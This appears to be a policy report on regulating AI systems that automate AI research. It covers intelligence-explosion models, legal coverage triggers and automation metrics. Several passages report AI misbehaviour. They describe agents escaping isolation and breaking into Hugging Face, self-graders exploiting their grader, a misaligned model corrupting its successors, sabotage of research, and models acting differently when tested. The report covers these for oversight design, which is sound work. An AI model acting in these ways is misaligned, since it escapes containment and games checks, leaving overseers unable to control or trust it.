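# Governing AI systems that can design their successors: monitoring, security and oversight institutions

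## Why AI that builds AI needs rules of its own

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems. People have long used tools to build better tools. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for instance. With AI, the share of the work that the tools do has grown quickly. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026.

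In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Policy writers now use the phrase more loosely to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

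### The stages of building a model

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, takes each new model through much the same stages. Researchers choose ideas to try, engineers turn them into code, and the team runs experiments to find out which work. The team then uses the best combination in a training run, which can last three months or more. This run sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Evaluators test the model's capabilities and safety, and the company decides whether to release it.

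AI systems do more of the work in some of these stages than in others. An engineer can now state a goal and leave an AI system to write the program, run it and repair it. In an experiment, the system sets up the run, reads the results and tries again. It can also find faults in training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the cause to one obscure setting in about two hours. In evaluation, one AI system grades the work of another. For example, an automated reviewer reads every change to Anthropic's code. It is still mostly people who choose which problems deserve attention. Handing over the whole cycle, in the sense of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), would include handing over that choice.

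Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in-house, whether or not it ever releases the model to the public. For automated research, internal deployment matters more than release, because that is when one model starts work on the next.

### Assistance, supervision and the closed loop

People may check the code an AI system writes line by line, or never read it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies AI-driven improvement by who validates it. With AI assistance, a person reviews each change. In AI-led research under human supervision, the system generates improvements and tests them against an automatic signal, such as a score, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

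In April 2026, Anthropic ran a project in which AI did AI research under human supervision. Its staff gave a group of Claude agents a scoring rubric and the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. By Anthropic's own measure, 26% of its research and development ran with only high-level human supervision by August 2026.

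Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, nearly all of which belong to this supervised middle ground. They also warn that outsiders know about the practice inside frontier companies only from what those companies choose to publish.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build the next ones. Writers disagree about how much of this work AI must do for the term to apply. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes cases where people still do almost all of the work. A law that used Anthropic's definition would have no effect until people were no longer involved in the work, while one that used Ord's would cover every frontier developer today.

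### How the loop could accelerate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for taking seriously the loop in which AI builds better AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors. The paper concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data and code used with the chips a company already has. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model in its research almost at once.

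Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, but AI could add millions. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours at research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

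Whether the loop then speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Doubling research input multiplies the quality of the software by 2 to the power r. If r is 0.5, doubling the workforce improves the software by a factor of 1.41. The better software enlarges the workforce by the same factor, which then improves the software by a factor of only 1.19. Each round adds less than the one before, and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace holds steady, and if r is above 1, each round adds more than the one before and progress accelerates.

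Chan and colleagues write dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all of the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

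The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

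That result holds only if AI already does all of the research, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. r is also poorly known. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

### What could slow it down

Research has shown diminishing returns in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The model allows for this through β, so the argument is about the data used to estimate r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, so the true r may be higher than estimated. It may also be lower, because the data come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on hardware.

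Researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of it. This is the most serious objection to the tenfold figure, and Ho and Whitfill raise it themselves. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If it stays fixed while labour grows, only a third of the effect remains, and all their estimates of r drop below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted data from four leading laboratories to two versions of an economic model and got divergent answers. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends mainly on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, but compute would be a much weaker constraint if small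 experiments can predict what works at full size.

*Data.* After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having the model make its own attempts and a program check whether they succeeded. AI research partly fits that pattern, but biology mostly does not, because its feedback comes from slow and noisy laboratory work.

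*Tasks that resist automation.* When AI speeds up one part of a process, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If two steps each take half the time and AI makes one of them instantaneous, the whole process is only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Judgement about research is the step most likely to resist automation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both attempts as research, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and stopped with more than half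 of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI work, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

Slow training runs could limit how quickly AI systems can build better successors. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If a round takes three months, there can be only four a year, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not approach infinity in a finite time, as some economic models imply, unless the generation time shrank towards zero. Developers can shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody has direct evidence of how much time this can save.

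*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now. It measures capability in points on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. By its estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which Claude models climbed 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

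The tenfold figure is therefore best read as what follows if the bottlenecks give way. It would be unsafe to plan on the assumption that they will give way or that they will hold. Only the companies have the numbers that would settle the matter, including how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI systems.

### Three risks

The proposals for regulating automated research respond to three worries. The first is that AI capabilities would advance faster than society can adapt. Some defences can speed up along with the threats, as in parts of cybersecurity, but others cannot. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it dose by dose. Ord adds that larger jumps between released models would remove the chance to learn from the failures of the models in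 between.

As people do less of the research, they could also lose oversight of it, because they have fewer chances to notice faults and less of the skill needed to fix them. A model with bad aims could corrupt the successors it helps to build. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation from one another broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which showed that models can already get outside the setting their developers intended.

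The third worry is that AI that builds AI could concentrate power. Courts, legislatures, rival firms and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. IFP, a US think tank, points out that the models a company uses internally could become more capable than those it sells. A state might also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and Chan and colleagues note that the prospect alone could tempt its rivals to strike first.

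IFP considers the three risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. They could turn out milder, because AI could also speed up safety research, and new technologies would still have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and permits. Still, many researchers are concerned. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in 2025, and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was not random, and the academics in it were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers.

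### Is it really "self-improvement"?

Some critics think the concept of recursive self-improvement is faulty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Much of the recent progress comes from training models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code. Models have become very good at code as a result, but this does not show that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Salvaggio has the same doubt about a benchmark-based estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Agents with the same training also tend to converge on the same ideas, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

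Research gives this some support. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works with an external check but degrades without one, and that models grading themselves learn to exploit the grader.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, object to the idea of a single mind improving itself. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation and that the next leap will come from large mixed populations of people and AI agents. They warn that policy built around the single mind aims to prevent "a technology that may never exist".

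*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that a whole research arrangement can do, with AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres all taking part, so it does not require a single AI that improves itself. The process is recursive because the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper cautions that more AI participation does not, on its own, prove that such a process is under way. In reply to doubts about AI's research judgement, Anthropic argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Even if AI never acquired good research taste, each person would be steering far more work than before.

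The critics are right about the word, and they have good reason to doubt closed loops that lack an outside check. Their case against the r model is weaker, because the model describes a laboratory and its workforce and would work the same way if every agent were a narrow specialist. A narrow acceleration could also do harm. Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration in the near term is more likely to be confined to checkable tasks such as software and mathematics, and breaking into computer systems requires much the same skills. The objection does change what a rule should target. A machine that rewrites itself may never exist, but regulators can already observe what share of research AI performs and who checks it.

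### Why release is the wrong trigger

Attaching legal duties to a model's public release makes sense when the harm comes from what customers do with it. But a model that automates AI research can do that work inside the company before it is released. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If research moved at ten times today's pace, six months would bring as much progress as five years does now, and by the end of such a review, the model being reviewed might be several generations behind the one the company was using internally.

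A company may also decide not to release a model. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They gave commercial reasons: selling such a model helps competitors, and serving customers uses chips that could go to research. Others said that companies need revenue and investors too much to hold back their best products. Both views could be true of a company that sold a weaker version and kept the stronger one for itself.

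Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Regulating the use of AI to build AI requires several things that rules on releasing models do not. Without a product launch to trigger it, the law must identify the developers it covers in some other way, such as by how capable their systems are at AI research. Companies would have to report how far they have automated their research and what has gone wrong. Someone must decide who may approve wider internal use of a new model and how securely the company must protect its weights. Independent examiners need access to the work to check the company's account of it, and a public body needs the staff to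 act on what they find. If the pace of research becomes dangerous, governments will want a lawful way to limit it and some assurance that rival countries are doing the same.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use these powers, if badly drafted, to slow every company except a favourite. They still favour preparing in advance, because an acceleration lasting only months would be over before an ordinary legislature had finished its hearings.

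## Deciding which developers and systems the rules cover

Legislators and researchers have proposed five triggers that could replace a product launch: training compute, research spending, measured capability, the degree of automation, and how a company sets up its research system. The law must settle which companies have duties and which of their models those duties cover, and a test that works for companies can fail for models.

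California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the reviewers must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour tests that are easy to apply and check, but none of them concerns whether a test picks out the dangerous cases.

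The tests are easier to compare using an invented developer that spends $6 billion a year on research. Its flagship model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and the weights fill 2 terabytes. It also uses a smaller research model, only in-house, that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Research takes 60% of its computing power, customers 35% and safety work 5%. It has 1,000 research staff and runs 20,000 AI agents.

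### Training compute

A company can estimate training compute before it starts. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. The example developer's flagship takes up 2 terabytes, which is a trillion weights at two bytes each. If it uses every weight on every token, it would have trained on about 83 trillion tokens. Outsiders can check the order of magnitude from the hardware. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 160,000 chips for three months, and it is hard to hide that many chips or the electricity they draw.

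SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

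AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. The European Union's AI Act already uses that figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The lower threshold would cover more companies, and the bill would also extend California's rules to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

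A compute threshold is a weak guide to what a model can do because it counts only the operations used to train it. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. The count also excludes the computing power used to run a model after training, so the example developer could double its 20,000 agents without raising its legal total. Yet the threshold covers a company that trains one very large model, even if that company automates none of its research.

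Earlier drafters tried to correct for this. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that met both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a training cost above $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state body would have set the compute threshold from 2027, while the $100 million minimum stayed in place. An adjustable threshold can keep up with the technology, but it leaves developers less certain whether the law will cover them next year.

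### Research spending

Both new Californian bills also use a company's research spending as a criterion. AB 1 would impose some duties on every frontier developer. The strongest duties, including having evaluators placed inside the company, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

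SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cover a smaller group of developers. Senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general presented it on the same day as AB 1 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). It would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the last 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP. These details come from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but also criticise it at length.

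For automated research, spending is a better basis for coverage than revenue. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $6 billion a year, sell nothing, and never count as large under SB 53. Spending is also fairly easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. The 12-month window delays coverage very little for a big spender. Starting from zero, the example developer would pass SB 27's threshold in two months and AB 1's in a week.

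Deciding which spending counts as frontier research is harder. The same chips may serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, and a company that makes its own chips can put almost any price on their use. SB 1047 addressed the pricing problem by valuing compute at the average market price of cloud services.

A spending test also misses cheap research. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* reports that recursive self-improvement is beginning to spread from the frontier companies to other businesses, few of which would spend $100 million. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses several measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million in annual AI research spending and 500 AI employees. It also adds a separate capability requirement. A company would find it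 harder to avoid so many measures, but the state would have more to check.

| Rule | Developers covered | Models covered | Example developer | Its research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Trained, or began training, a model above 10^26 FLOP; "large" if revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10^26 FLOP | Covered; "large" if its revenue is high enough | Not covered |
| AB 1 (bill) | Frontier developers, with the line at 10^25 FLOP; "large" if frontier research spending exceeds $100 million a year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered, with the strongest duties | Not covered |
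| SB 27 (bill) | Over $1 billion of frontier research spending in 12 months, and a model above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |

### How research escapes through a smaller model

All three rules cover the example developer but not the model it uses for research. AB 1 would require a developer to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and Mowshowitz notes that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as such a risk. SB 27 would make a company wait before using a new frontier model for AI research. Neither requirement would apply to the example developer's model, which was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer could have 20,000 copies doing research the day after training ends.

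A developer could also keep making such models without much difficulty. The chips that trained the flagship in three months could train the research model in about 35 hours. The compute used for the flagship could train 62 of them, or a new one every six days for a year. If the bills keep SB 53's method of counting, repeated upgrades to a single model would eventually push it over the threshold because each upgrade adds to the model's total, but the count starts again at zero for a model trained from scratch.

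How much this matters depends on how good a small model can be. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that a company could still use under a wait of several months. Average rates of progress suggest that small models lag by longer than that. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, and each doubling is equivalent to doubling the training compute, the research model needs six doublings, or about 27 months of progress, to match a flagship trained with 62 times as much compute.

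Still, the exemption is a serious flaw. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model then gains ability faster than it would through general progress. SB 53's definition does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. The gap would also close faster if research sped up, which is the situation the bill is meant for. At ten times today's pace of research, the 27 months would shrink to less than three.

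The exemption could leave a whole company outside SB 27. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP towards the $1 billion threshold. If the example developer assigned $5.1 billion of its $6 billion to smaller models, the remaining $900 million would be below that threshold. A regulator could reply that experiments on small models are research for the next flagship, but the two sides would then be arguing over the purpose of each experiment.

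Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Most small experiments could go on as before, because SB 27's wait would let a company train and evaluate a new model and would restrict only its use in research. This weakens the argument that some exemption is needed because frontier companies train many small models and nobody wants a legal process for each. Without any exemption, however, the rule might cover trivial helpers, such as a small program that filters training data. A revised exemption could keep those out and still let the rule cover any model, whatever its size, that writes research code or chooses experiments.

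Research can also move outside the company. A start-up could use the example developer's flagship to do AI research without any wait, and the developer might later obtain the results. Companies can restrict such use. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for two Claude models, which describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at helping outsiders build frontier models. But Anthropic adopted these safeguards partly to avoid helping competitors, and a company has no such motive to restrict a friendly contractor.

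### Measured capability

A capability test directly measures whether a model can do the work of AI researchers, so rules based on one could cover a small model that is good at research and exempt a large one that is not. SB 53 already relies on such tests but lets the companies choose them. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

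The leading companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at compressing two years of AI research progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels. A model reached "High" if, compared with 2024, it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

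Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels. The first applied when using a model had accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The second applied when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

These tests can produce different results for the same company. If the example developer's progress became three times as fast as in all the earlier periods, the developer would have crossed Anthropic's line and probably Google DeepMind's first level, but would not have met the speed test for OpenAI's "Critical" level. With 20 agents for each researcher, it might well have reached OpenAI's "High" level, though the number of agents doesn't prove how useful they are.

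Measurement is also slow, expensive and open to dispute. Evaluators can test a model properly only once it exists, and by then its developer has made most of the investment. Results depend on the benchmark. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. Counting expected acceleration gives earlier warning, but outsiders cannot verify an expectation, and a more optimistic company could report from the same evidence that it had not met the threshold. If meeting the threshold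 brought legal duties, a company that reported candidly would bear them while its rivals did not. One of IFP's criteria for good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

A threshold can still help people with different expectations agree on a rule. Much of the dispute over limiting automated research comes from different predictions about how far it will go. IFP therefore proposes conditional rules that specify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and apply only once a company passes a set level. Someone who expects AI never to reach that level gives up little by accepting the rule.

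### The degree of automation

A law could instead cover developers according to how much of their research AI does. This comes closest to the underlying worry, since a company can automate its research with models of any size, but lawmakers would have to decide what to count. A law that applied above 50% would cover Anthropic if it counted code, of which AI writes more than 80%, but not if it counted research led by AI, which stands at 26%. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months, but that figure doesn't measure AI's share of the research.

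At the example developer, 20,000 of the 21,000 "workers" are agents, or 95%. If people still choose every question and approve every result, Ginns and colleagues would not count any of the work as recursive self-improvement, because they reserve the term for a fully closed loop. If a law used this definition, a company could avoid it by having an employee click "approve" at the end of each round. Current practice is already close to a fully closed loop. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI running experiments that people direct.

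Automation is hard to check from outside because most of the evidence is in work logs and staff surveys that the company controls. Salvaggio notes that even METR, which had seen internal data, attached "substantial uncertainty" to its estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress. A legal trigger based on automation would also give companies a reason to stop keeping good figures, unless the law required them to measure by a common method.

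### How the research system is set up

The same model can be fairly harmless in one arrangement and risky in another. Suppose one of the example developer's agents adjusts training settings to improve a score that people have defined, on computers cut off from the rest of the network. The developer then lets the agent rewrite the scoring test, start large training runs and use the winning model as the next researcher. Compute, spending and measured capability are unchanged, but nobody outside the process checks the result any more.

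The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is trying to turn this difference into usable thresholds. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, self-improvement will probably build up through better models, better tools and better ways of connecting agents rather than arrive in a single breakthrough, so a test of the model alone would miss part of it. There is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The first article in the institute's series, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, covers how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

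A Chinese commentator has made a more detailed proposal, though it is not Chinese law. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts to build itself"), an article from the business newspaper *Economic Observer*, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by capability and catastrophic risk without breaking the loop into its parts. It sets out five tiers.

| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed requirement |
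|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limits on resources; compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

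Four "gates" go with the tiers. The first limits the AI's authority to modify itself and do original research, and the second controls its access to key resources. The third divides the stages of research so that no single system can both make a change and judge it. The fourth requires human approval for every major change. The third is the most useful for a regulator, because closed loops go wrong when a model grades its own work, and because an inspector can look for this division without first deciding how intelligent the model is.

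Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how the tiers might work. It searches for better algorithms, but people decide how to score them, so it seems to belong in the second tier. HyperAgents, from researchers at Meta, is harder to place. It can change the agent that makes the modifications, which suggests the third tier or higher, but it does not retrain the underlying model, and people supply the test environment and computing power.

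The example developer would be in the third tier if its agents proposed hypotheses and changed the design of new models. It would reach the fourth, and need a licence, once they did "most" of the research process, so regulators would again have to measure automation. Configuration is also the easiest of the five triggers to change. An engineer can alter an agent's permissions in minutes, so an annual inspection would prove little. The article recommends tamper-proof experiment logs and real access to the models for outside bodies. Both would help, but they make this trigger the most expensive to check and impractical for picking out companies from the whole economy.

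### Using a cheap test first

The tests that are easiest to apply identify companies well but often miss the systems that matter inside them, while the harder ones have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A workable law could therefore use spending or compute to decide which developers it covers, then apply its duties to every model those developers use for AI research. Systems that can change their own tests or put their own results to use would carry stronger duties. This approach would cover the example developer's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model without requiring the state to inspect thousands of smaller businesses. The spending total should include research on models of every size, or the accounting loophole in SB 27 would remain.

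This approach would still miss a small company that found a cheap way to automate research. A regulator could reduce that risk with a reserve power to apply the rules to a named company based on evidence of its capability. That power would leave companies less certain of whether the rules will apply to them and create more room for favouritism.

Any state test might also be short-lived. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced the draft in Congress.

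## Measuring how much AI research is automated

A developer can hand most of its coding to AI and still improve its models no faster than before if something else limits the research. An overseer therefore has to measure how much of the research AI does separately from how quickly the models improve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An overseer would also want to know how quickly capabilities are improving and how far the company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one.

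### Fourteen possible measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the fullest list of metrics, with fourteen. In the table below, the first five come from experiments on AI systems, the next two from surveys of staff, and the next three from monitoring daily work. Companies could compile the last four largely from records they already keep. The final column gives the paper's estimate of how feasible each metric is.

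| Measure | What it can show | Main weaknesses | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Which work AI could take over, and whether safety research lags behind | Mostly software engineering; answers leak into training data; models soon reach the top score | High |
| 2. Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive; results vary with the task and the people's skill | Moderate |
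| 3. Staged sabotage | How often oversight systems catch an AI told to subvert research | No evidence on whether an AI would try this unprompted | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How much oversight the AI needs | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them | High |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of software progress | Does not identify the cause, or the best score possible | Moderate to high |
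| 6. Staff surveys | Perceived speed-up by team and task | Novelty inflates the answers and habit deflates them | High |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | Reliance on AI where mistakes cost most | Staff may play down AI's role | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Intrudes on privacy; misses thinking done away from the screen | Moderate |
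| 9. Defects in AI's work | How much gets past review | Companies define "defect" and "review" differently | Low to moderate |
| 10. Real attempts to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Hard to tell sabotage from confusion; successful evasion goes uncounted | Low to moderate |
| 11. Headcount and spread of performance | Fewer people doing the work, or a few pulling ahead | Funding and hiring cycles have the same effects | Moderate to high |
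| 12. Division of compute | Growth in the computing power that runs agents in-house | Companies classify their work differently | Moderate to high |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Chip prices and larger training runs also move it | High |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rule | Moderate to high |

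Most of these measures are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. Benchmarks give earlier warning, but their scores are a poor guide to how soon AI will do actual research work.

Several of the measures are more useful together. Suppose the example developer pays its 1,000 research staff $1 million each and spends the other $5 billion of its research budget on compute. Compute then makes up 83% of research spending. If the developer spends another $3 billion on a bigger training run, the share rises to 89%, although AI does no more of the research than before. Figures on how the developer divides its compute would distinguish this kind of rise from one caused by automation. If compute for research agents grows faster than compute for serving customers, the developer is probably automating more of its research, but if both grow at the same rate, it may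 just be getting bigger.

Headcount is also easy to misread. A company close to fully automating its research might still be hiring researchers, because AI can make each of them more valuable as long as some step still depends on people.

### How much of the work AI does

The share of code that AI writes, now above 80% at Anthropic, is the simplest of these figures to collect. It is crude, because a line of a throwaway test script counts as much as a line of a new training method.

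Anthropic's broader measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report in their paper on an intelligence explosion that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The broader measure is closer to what an overseer needs because it covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, and they may share the blind spots of the systems whose work they rate.

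OpenAI and Google have given vaguer accounts. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents that run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Both statements would be true of either a company whose researchers occasionally consult a chatbot or one that has handed entire projects to AI. OpenAI could not yet hand everything over to GPT-6, which fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

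### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose researchers at the example developer spend 30% of their time coding, and AI makes 80% of that coding ten times faster. The affected work shrinks from 24% of the original time (0.3 × 0.8) to 2.4%, and the other 76% takes as long as before. The whole job now takes 78.4% of the original time, so research is about 1.28 times as fast (1/0.784). The company could truthfully report that AI does 80% of its coding, but even if that coding took no time, research would be only about 1.32 times as fast.

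Counting lines of code doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July analysis, METR (2026) offers two very different explanations for the increase. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little because the rest of the research cannot keep up. Or coding may have become only modestly faster, with extra code valuable enough that engineers write much more of it. The analysis rests on Thomas Kwa's assumptions, which others at METR disagree with.

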